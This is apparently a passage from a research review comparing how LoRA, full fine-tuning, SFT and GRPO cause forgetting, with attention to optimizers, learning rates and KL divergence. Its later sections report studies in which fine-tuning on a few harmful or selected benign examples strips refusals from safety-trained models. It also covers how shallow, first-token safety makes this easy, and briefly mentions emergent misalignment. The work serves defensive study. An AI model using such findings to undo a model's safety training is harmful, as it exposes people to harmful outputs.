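They also reproduced the 2024 ranking, in which LoRA learned less and forgot less, from their own Llama runs by keeping only the learning rate with the best maths score for each method. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Choosing runs by new-task score alone had selected a point on full fine-tuning's frontier where forgetting was severe.

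This is good evidence about maths, but Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning did slightly better on the same maths examples. LoRA's largest advantage was on code, which the 7B experiments didn't cover. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues list LoRA learning rates only for the maths task. A lower learning rate could plausibly shrink the 18.5-point gap on code, but nobody has shown this by repeating the comparison with a full sweep.

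A learning rate set in advance can also put LoRA at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with preset rates and 15 seeds each. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6 per cent and LoRA 82.6. On validation data, both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate, but using the preset rate lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA's deficit on the new task could therefore come entirely from the preset rate. Biderman and colleagues also found LoRA sensitive to the learning rate, since no rate they tried other than the best one brought it within 10 per cent of its best score. If the rate is unsuitable, LoRA may forget little because it learned little, and researchers may then credit the method itself for the low forgetting.

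### The optimizer as a confound

The optimizer can change the comparison even when every learning rate is well tuned. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. If an update has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, Muon makes all three roughly equal, so the weights change substantially even in directions where they would barely have changed.

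Liu and colleagues pretrained two copies of GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each copy with each optimizer on maths, code and instruction following. The optimizer used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting every time. Plain gradient descent learned reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

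Their explanation starts from the loss on pretraining text, which is near a minimum when pretraining ends. Near a minimum the slope is close to zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves. For one weight matrix, they approximate this rise as

forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔW · x‖²

where ΔW is the change to the matrix and x is what the matrix receives as input when the model reads pretraining text. An update does little harm if it barely changes the output on these old inputs. Pretraining with AdamW leaves inputs in which a few numbers are large and most are close to zero, while Muon leaves inputs that are more evenly spread. An update from the same optimizer fits the pattern better and disturbs the old outputs less. They prove that, for a given improvement on the new task, the matching optimizer comes within a constant factor of the least possible forgetting. The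 proof relies on strong simplifications, including treating the new-task loss as a straight line.

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with Adam, for one epoch on 100,000 maths examples. They first ran a learning rate sweep for each method, and they used rank 8 for LoRA. They measured earlier abilities by the average score on five common-sense tests, on which the original model scored 63.5.

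| Method | Optimizer | GSM8K | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LoRA | Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Full | Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA | Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

How LoRA compared with full fine-tuning depended on the optimizer. With Adam, LoRA learned 2 points less and kept about 1 point more, an ordinary trade-off. With Muon, it learned 2 points more and forgot less, so a researcher who used only Muon might conclude that LoRA is simply better. Switching from Adam to Muon lowered full fine-tuning's maths score by 4 points and hardly affected LoRA's. Qu and colleagues argue that LoRA's limits on the update also limit the damage from a mismatched optimizer, and this protection weakened at high ranks. They also left out tests on which full fine-tuning caused negligible forgetting. That makes sense for studying optimizers, but it could make LoRA look better than full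 fine-tuning, because it removes tests on which only LoRA might have forgotten.

Biderman and colleagues used LionW for their 2024 result on code. Liu and colleagues place LionW in the same family as AdamW, so an optimizer mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, and the learning rate is a more likely cause.

The mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers matters more as developers pretrain more models with Muon, including the trillion-weight Kimi K2. The evidence that this mismatch increases forgetting comes from Llama 2 and from models with fewer than a billion weights. *ProLand* (2026), which introduces another way of training LoRA matrices, describes a larger test with Moonlight models pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The models pretrained with Muon scored higher on four benchmarks when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW. This result supports using the same optimizer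 for both stages, but the test didn't measure the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

### Rank and penalties

LoRA users can also trade learning against forgetting by changing the rank instead of the learning rate. In the 2024 study, higher ranks learned more and forgot more, especially on the question-and-answer examples. After four epochs on code examples, rank 16 scored 35.8 on HumanEval and 65.2 on earlier abilities, against 49.8 and 63.1 for rank 256. Here, choosing the lower rank to avoid forgetting would have been a poor choice, because it preserved only about 2 points of earlier ability and gave up 14 points of learning.

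Another option is a penalty for moving the LoRA weights away from their starting values. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, weight the penalty by how much each number matters to earlier abilities:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here wᵢ is a trained number, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance, computed from the squared gradient on a few batches of common-sense questions. A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on GSM8K at rank 16 with seven values of λ, from 1 to a million, to trace a frontier.

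| LoRA run | GSM8K | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24.8 | 60.9 |
| Equal penalty on every number, weaker setting | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| Equal penalty on every number, stronger setting | 18.4 | 65.7 |
| Penalty weighted by importance, weaker setting | 25.3 | 63.5 |
| Penalty weighted by importance, stronger setting | 24.0 | 64.9 |

Plain LoRA clearly forgets more than it has to for what it learns. Even the equal penalty kept 2.4 more points of earlier ability with no loss on GSM8K. Weighting by importance helped most at the stronger setting, where it avoided most of the fall in GSM8K accuracy. Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, which probably makes their method look better than it is, although estimates from either of two of these datasets alone still reduced forgetting on all three.

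This frontier contains no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether LoRA forgets less. Prashant and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can benefit from a penalty too, so comparing penalized LoRA with unpenalized full fine-tuning would mix the effect of the penalty with that of the low rank.

### Results on newer models

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer but small model. Across four sets of questions, full fine-tuning learned 549 answers and forgot 703, while LoRA at rank 16 learned 551 and forgot 705. Because the two methods learned almost the same amount, the comparison is unusually direct, and it shows no advantage for LoRA. But both used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and Liu and colleagues found that this optimizer causes a lot of forgetting. A low-rank limit might still reduce forgetting under a different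 training setup.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five related methods on larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA forgot least in four of six maths settings and in both coding settings.

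The choice of LoRA variant made a large difference to forgetting when Li and colleagues trained Llama on code. The loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with ordinary LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA, which starts the small matrices from the strongest components of the original weights. PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher on one programming test and 0.9 lower on another, so it didn't clearly learn more. A result for ordinary LoRA may therefore not apply to its variants, even at the same rank.

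Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced methods of this kind. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options using separate validation data, and only nine reported repeated training runs for both the new method and the main method it was compared with.

Their own experiments show that ordinary LoRA performs well against related methods on newer models, but they don't include full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether LoRA beats it. Liu and colleagues' frontiers include both methods, but they cover no model newer than Llama 2 and only one maths dataset. The finding that a well-tuned full fine-tuning run can beat LoRA on both gain and drop still needs to be tested on newer models and on code, where LoRA had its strongest result.

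## Can divergence from the original model serve as a common yardstick?

Comparing forgetting between SFT and GRPO, or between full fine-tuning and LoRA, takes many runs, because researchers have to find runs with equal gains on the new task and then test each model's earlier abilities. A single number for how far a model has moved from the original would make this much easier if it predicted how much those abilities decline. Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to new-task prompts have shifted, as measured by KL divergence, regardless of the training method.

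### Forward and reverse KL

For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. KL divergence has two directions, each summed over all possible answers:

forward KL = KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

reverse KL = KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero if the models agree completely and positive otherwise. They are measured in nats because they use the natural logarithm. Forward KL averages over the original model's answers, so it grows when the fine-tuned model stops giving answers that the original often gave. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers, so it grows when that model often gives answers that the original rarely gave. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026), which compares fine-tuning updates under a common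 limit on divergence, uses forward KL because it responds directly to the loss of old behaviour.

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. The table shows the original model and four possible fine-tuned versions.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional, always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | infinite |
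| B only, always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | infinite |
| Proportional, 99% right | 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.00625 | 0.00375 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| Mostly B, 99% right | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00625 | 0.00375 | 2.85 | 3.76 |

The proportional model that is always right still gives A three times the probability of B, as the original did. Its reverse KL is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.15) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) = ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The B-only model has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats. Both models would score 100% on an accuracy test, so only the divergence distinguishes them.

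Forward KL is infinite for both models because the sum includes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0) for answer C. It is finite only if the fine-tuned model gives some probability to every answer the original might give. Language models normally do, since they give every token a probability above zero, but forward KL can still become very large. If the proportional model's total probability on wrong answers falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its forward KL rises from 3.19 to 5.03. By this measure it is then further from the original than the mostly-B model, although it has kept the original's preference between the right answers.

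So forward KL on new-task prompts partly measures how well the model has learned the task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the divergence into a part due to the change in success rate and a part due to changes in the mix of right answers and in the mix of wrong answers. For the mostly-B model, 3.19 nats come from reaching 99 per cent success, and the other 0.58 come from moving probability from A to B. Only the 0.58 nats could be avoided at the same accuracy. The paper's theory assumes the link between KL and forgetting, and only for models with equal success on the new task.

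### Estimating KL for a language model

A language model can write far too many different answers for anyone to sum over them all. But the divergence between whole answers is a sum of divergences at each token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average over answers y from P of Σₜ KL(P(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ Q(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

To estimate the KL divergence, a researcher chooses a set of prompts and generates answers with the model whose answers the formula averages over, which is the original for forward KL and the fine-tuned model for reverse KL. The researcher then runs both models on these answers, computes the KL between their probability distributions over the vocabulary at each position, and sums or averages the results.

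*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) estimates reverse KL this way on held-out prompts, using answers the trained model writes by choosing its most probable token at each step. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it uses only one answer per prompt and can miss changes in the model's less likely answers.

Summing KL divergence over tokens gives a very different number from averaging it. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 over 1,000, so totals from tasks with short and long answers aren't comparable. The choice of prompts matters even more. They can come from the new task, tests of earlier abilities, or a set of harmful requests, and the same model can have a small divergence on one set and a large one on another.

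### The evidence that KL predicts forgetting

Most of the evidence in *RL's Razor* comes from the small digit-sorting network described earlier. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. They measured forgetting on the clothing images. They swept 15 learning rates and included mid-training checkpoints, which gave about 500 models per method.

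In a plot of forgetting against forward KL on the digit images, SFT and GRPO fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The experiments also included SFT with two arbitrary labelling schemes, one of which labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". These schemes had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same curve linked forgetting to KL.

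They then fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change:

| Measure of change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

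Forward KL predicted forgetting much better than measures based on weights or activations, but only slightly better than reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning protects old abilities by changing few weights. They found that few weights changed because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the changes were no longer confined to a few weights, and the model performed equally well.

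On language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. However, the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that noise caused them. The table also compares rival measures only on the toy network.

A correlation across a sweep of learning rates could arise because longer and harsher training increases both KL and forgetting. This can't be the whole explanation, because weight change also grows during training, yet it predicted forgetting much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing the labels directly. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities for the ten digits, removed those of the wrong parity, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In the worked example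 above, this would give 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

SFT could also match reinforcement learning on digits and clothing when its labels came from a network already trained with reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the final distribution of answers matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

The oracle test doesn't completely isolate the effect of KL, because the oracle labels also lower the loss at the start of training. In the worked example, SFT would start from an average loss of 2.17 on proportional labels and 3.00 on B-only labels. Prashant and colleagues argue that high-loss batches can do the most damage per update, so gentler updates could explain part of the oracle's advantage.

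### Why reinforcement learning might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning tends towards the nearest solution. It treats a whole answer as a single choice, with a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Sample answers from the current model and keep the right ones. The kept answers follow the current model's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the current model.
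2. Train the model towards the kept answers. The policy gradient, which reinforcement learning uses to update the model, points in the same direction as the gradient of SFT on those answers.

If the model completes the second step exactly each time, the process converges to the always-correct solution with the smallest reverse KL from the original model. SFT has no such tendency, because its target depends on the labels. If the labels were always B, SFT would move towards the B-only model.

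The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models, to which neural networks don't in general belong, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the errors in the second step add up to a finite total. This second condition matters even in the four-answer example. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact policy gradient in tiny steps. Each right answer's score then rises in proportion to its current probability, so A's score initially rises three times as fast as B's and the gap widens. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, nearly all the probability ends up on A, and the reverse KL approaches ln(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats. This is above the minimum of 1.61 but well below the 3.00 of the B-only model. Policy gradient therefore favours right answers that the original model already preferred, but it doesn't necessarily find the closest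 solution.

The theorem is about reverse KL, but the best predictor in the experiments was forward KL. This difference doesn't matter if the model can reach the proportional solution exactly. Forward KL is infinite for every solution that is always right, but the part that differs between them is also smallest for the proportional one. For a real network that can only approximate this solution, the two directions may favour different models.

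KL is also used to describe the training objectives, where it measures distance from an ideal model for the task instead of from the original. SFT minimises KL(ideal ‖ trained), and reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original minimises KL(trained ‖ ideal). The direction alone doesn't determine which method forgets less. When Chen and colleagues used a single bell curve to represent all the model's answers in their simulation, overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 for SFT and 0.70 for reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the time each method had learned the new task. Reinforcement learning did better only in the two-curve version described earlier. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied both the direction of KL in the training loss and the model that wrote the training answers, and found that the learning rate predicted forgetting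 better than either.

### Results that don't fit the curve

Chen and colleagues tested the claim on their two smallest models, estimating forward KL from 100 evaluation examples per task. The table gives KL / drop for each run.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
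| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the higher KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and drop is 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation in drop.

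The correlation is weak partly because all the tasks are on one scale. KL values in the hundreds occur only on Countdown and are almost certainly totals over long answers. Without the Countdown runs, the correlation rises to 0.61. But differences between tasks are themselves a problem for a common yardstick. A KL of 3.0 went with a 14-point drop for Qwen on MMLU, while a KL of 70.6 went with no drop for Llama on Countdown.

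In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on raw documents, either synthetic news that contradicts the models' existing knowledge or biomedical texts. They measured the average KL per token on the training data and correlated it with the losses on IFEval and MATH.

| Model and documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with MATH loss |
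|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that runs further from the original model forgot less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note. With six runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the eight does. The biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation for KL divergence to explain. These results do not confirm the claim, but they are not strong evidence against it either.

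In a more direct test from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned as usual but added a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. On the news documents, the penalty reduced Qwen2.5 3B's drop on IFEval from 8.3 to 2.6 points and its drop on MATH from 13.4 to 1.1. It also lowered the model's score on questions about the news by 7 points, so some of the protection may come from learning less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the IFEval drop grew from 17.1 to 20.4 points with the penalty. Holding down KL on the training text therefore doesn't reliably protect other abilities.

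*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a sharper exception, in which the reinforcement learning model retained more earlier ability than the SFT model despite having a larger forward KL, measured on the tests of those earlier abilities. However, the reinforcement learning run started from the finished SFT model instead of the original, so it is a poor comparison of the two methods. The study also gives no KL figures, so the size of the discrepancy is unclear.

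### What KL on new-task prompts can't show

KL is mathematically much more firmly tied to forgetting when researchers measure it on the old task's own prompts. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the original model has fully learned a task, so that its probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers, the rise in loss on that task after fine-tuning exactly equals the forward KL on its prompts. The loss is the average of −ln π(y) over the true answers. Fine-tuning changes it from the average of −ln π₀(y) to the average of −ln π(y), and the difference is the forward KL.

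For test scores instead of loss, KL gives only an upper limit. *TMS* (2026) contains a proof that, for any score between 0 and 1,

change in average score ≤ average over prompts of √(2 · reverse KL)

With a reverse KL of 0.02 nats per answer, the score could change by at most 20 points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound doesn't rule out any change. The score can fall a lot when the KL is large, but it doesn't have to, because a model can reword its answers without making them worse. This is one way the reinforcement learning model in the circuit study could have moved further from the original model and still retained more.

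The limit also holds only for the prompts on which the researcher measured KL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and concludes that limiting KL on the current task prevents forgetting only if its prompts are close enough to those of the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues have good reason to use new-task prompts, since a language model has too many earlier abilities to measure KL on all of them. But these bounds don't guarantee that new-task prompts can stand in for old ones. They could work well in a three-layer network with two tasks, and less well in a language model whose new task is chemistry and whose old behaviour includes refusing harmful requests.

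KL also measures how far a model has moved from the original, but not in which direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents did most harm to skills such as following instructions, mathematics and programming, which had improved most when developers turned the pretrained model into an assistant. Across seven tests, the correlation between that improvement and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. They conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. A model that has moved in that direction and one that has only adopted a new layout for its answers could have the same KL from the original but very different drops in test scores.

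### Comparing methods at equal divergence

Even if KL predicted forgetting perfectly, comparing methods at equal KL would not show which of them forgets less. Suppose GRPO gains 20 points on the new task with a KL of 2 and loses 1 point on earlier tasks, while SFT reaches a KL of 8 for the same gain and loses 7 points. If a researcher matches divergence by picking an SFT run with a KL of 2, that run also loses 1 point, so the methods appear to forget equally. But the SFT run gained only 9 points on the new task, so the comparison hides GRPO's advantage, which was learning the task with less divergence.

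Comparing methods at equal KL can test whether divergence explains the difference in forgetting. If SFT's scores still drop more than GRPO's at the same KL, something other than divergence contributes. When runs are compared at equal gains, KL takes little compute to measure and can suggest which runs need the full set of tests.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Averaging KL divergence over a whole answer can hide a large change in a few tokens. Suppose a 300-token answer has a KL of 2 nats at each of the first five tokens and 0.01 at each of the rest. The average is about 0.043 nats per token, the same as for a model with a KL of 0.043 at every token. If the first five tokens decide whether the model refuses, these two models could behave very differently on harmful requests.

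Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusals depend heavily on those tokens. The pretrained Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Training that changes little more than the opening words of a model's answers can thus make it appear safe.

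They then gave the pretrained model and its safety-trained version the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Safety training mostly changed how an answer starts and did little to stop a harmful answer already under way.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples quickly undid the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates and to 87.9 per cent after six. Reverse KL on harmful requests, measured token by token, again changed most at the start of the answer.

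To test whether the early tokens caused the drop in refusals, Qi and colleagues changed the SFT loss. Their version reduces a token's influence on training as its probability rises above its probability under the original model, and does so much more sharply for tokens two to five than for later ones. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, its gradient keeps about 2 per cent of its normal weight at positions two to five and 89 per cent after the fifth. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

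| Training data | Harmful compliance, ordinary SFT | Harmful compliance, constrained SFT | New-task score, ordinary SFT | New-task score, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On the summarization and database query tasks, constraining the opening tokens prevented most of the safety loss and lowered performance on the new task by less than 2 points. On GSM8K, there was little safety loss to prevent, and the constraint lowered performance by over 4 points. The effect also depends on the model. Ordinary SFT on the same three harmless datasets raised Gemma 7B's harmful compliance by about 1 point or less, so there was very little for the constraint to prevent.

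*SafeCOMM* (2025) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning on telecommunications data. On harmful prompts, the fine-tuned models differed from the unsafe pretrained model mainly in the first few tokens. A larger KL is a good sign here because the reference is the unsafe model, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows which two models it compares.

### Can KL predict the loss of safety or persona?

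KL measured on harmful prompts can reflect changes in a model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless-looking training examples by how much they are likely to weaken a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on the examples with the lowest estimated risk, a model's KL from the original on harmful prompts stayed very small. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured reverse KL on prompts about ethics and toxicity after different kinds of reasoning training, and found larger shifts after SFT than after GRPO or distillation. But a model that has learned to write out its reasoning will have a large KL even if it reaches the same moral judgement as before.

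Anyone who has a set of harmful prompts can also count refusals on them directly. KL could still give an early warning, since the probability of a refusal can fall a long way before the model's most likely answer changes. KL on ordinary new-task prompts would be far more valuable if it predicted safety loss, because harmful prompts would then be unnecessary. The runs by Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this, since two of their tests measure safety, but they correlated KL with the average drop across those two tests and the tests of ability.

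The evidence is thinner for persona traits. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with several training objectives and measured narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy with a questionnaire-style test. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty left these traits practically unchanged, even with the largest amounts of training data. With small and medium amounts of data, most changes under the other objectives were also too small to distinguish from noise. ORPO, a preference-based method, did as well as the penalty. The experiment therefore suggests that the penalty is safe for these three traits, but it doesn't show that KL on mathematics prompts would predict a change in them.

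KL may also miss some changes of persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in general. It uses forward KL on a fixed pool of text to look for weight changes that barely affect the model's predictions, on the idea that a persona change alters "who is speaking, not what comes next". If that is right, a model's persona could shift considerably while its average KL on ordinary text stays close to zero.

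## Are comparisons of safety loss confounded in the same way?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday questions and instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses to harmful requests. Many later studies of safety loss start from this result, but the size of the loss varies greatly with the data and the training recipe.

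In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on all or part of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The original model averaged 1.18. Training on all of Alpaca raised the average to 1.38, and training on all of Dolly raised it to 1.61. Training on 100 random examples hardly changed it (1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly). But 100 harmless examples chosen for their large gradients and long answers raised it to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, about as much as openly harmful examples did (3.55). A study of "harmless fine-tuning" could therefore find almost no safety loss or a severe one, depending on which examples it used.

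### Learning rate and amount of training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, also looked for risky examples in harmless data. They scored each example by whether training on it would move the weights in the same direction as harmful training or safety training. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 1,000 of the riskiest Dolly examples. The harmful compliance rate was 71.3 per cent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 13.9 per cent at 10⁻⁵. Both runs had 1,250 updates (ten epochs with a batch size of 8), so the difference comes from the size of the steps.

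Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the new task, so we can't tell how much less the model learned at the lower learning rate. They chose the higher rate for their main experiments because it causes more safety loss. This makes sense when the aim is to tell risky examples from safe ones, but it means their headline numbers don't estimate what an ordinary user's fine-tuning would do. Guan and colleagues similarly found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple protection.

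A higher learning rate can also make an unsafe model safer. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their 100 risky examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions with answers. Harmfulness fell faster in the second stage when the learning rate was higher, probably because the model was forgetting what it had learned in the first. So the learning rate mostly affects how quickly a model moves away from its starting behaviour, which appears as safety loss when the model starts out safe.

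The two studies seem to disagree about how the amount of data affects safety, but neither isolates that effect. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples and measured safety with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. The score fell from about 5 before training to 3.8 with the smallest set and −0.3 with the largest. They kept the number of epochs fixed, so the largest set also meant more updates, about 62,500 compared with 3,750 for the smallest. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and fell as they added more. But they added the riskiest examples first, so those examples made up a smaller share of the larger sets.

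Batch size also confounds comparisons of safety loss. When Guan and colleagues mixed a few risky examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches made the model much more harmful. With 100 risky examples alone, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. The first result doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' advice to use small batches, because that advice assumes a learning rate low enough to avoid severe forgetting.

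Safety can also collapse suddenly. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in the harmful direction, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Two methods that stop before this drop will look equally safe. If one has a slightly higher learning rate or a few hundred more updates, it may reach the drop while the other doesn't, and a small difference in recipe will look like a large difference between methods.

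Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning are especially easy to confound in this way. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on the riskiest Dolly examples, and the harmful compliance rate was 10.7 per cent, compared with 71.3 for LoRA. They ran this test to see whether their risk scores carried over to full fine-tuning, and they don't claim that it is safer. The LoRA run had a learning rate ten times higher, and LoRA at 10⁻⁵ gave 13.9 per cent, close to the result for full fine-tuning. Someone who compared the first two rates without considering the learning rates would conclude that LoRA is nearly seven times as dangerous.

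Unequal training can also make a protective measure look harmful. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tested safety replay, which mixes examples of good assistant behaviour into the training data. In the safety-trained models, the harmful compliance rate was 9.6 points higher on average with replay than without it. But the ordinary runs used at most 15,000 examples with a batch size of 32, while the replay runs used the full datasets with a batch size of 16. On legal texts, three epochs come to about 1,400 updates for the ordinary run and 13,100 for replay, at the same peak learning rate. On healthcare questions, the replay run had about three times as many updates. The increase could come from the extra training, the replay examples, or both.

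### Whose answers the model trains on

The source of the answers can matter as much for refusals as it does for abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. They used the same recipe and five random seeds in each case. Training on the original answers made the model comply with harmful requests much more often. Training on its own answers made the model slightly safer after one epoch on Dolly, and only slightly less safe than before fine-tuning by the end.

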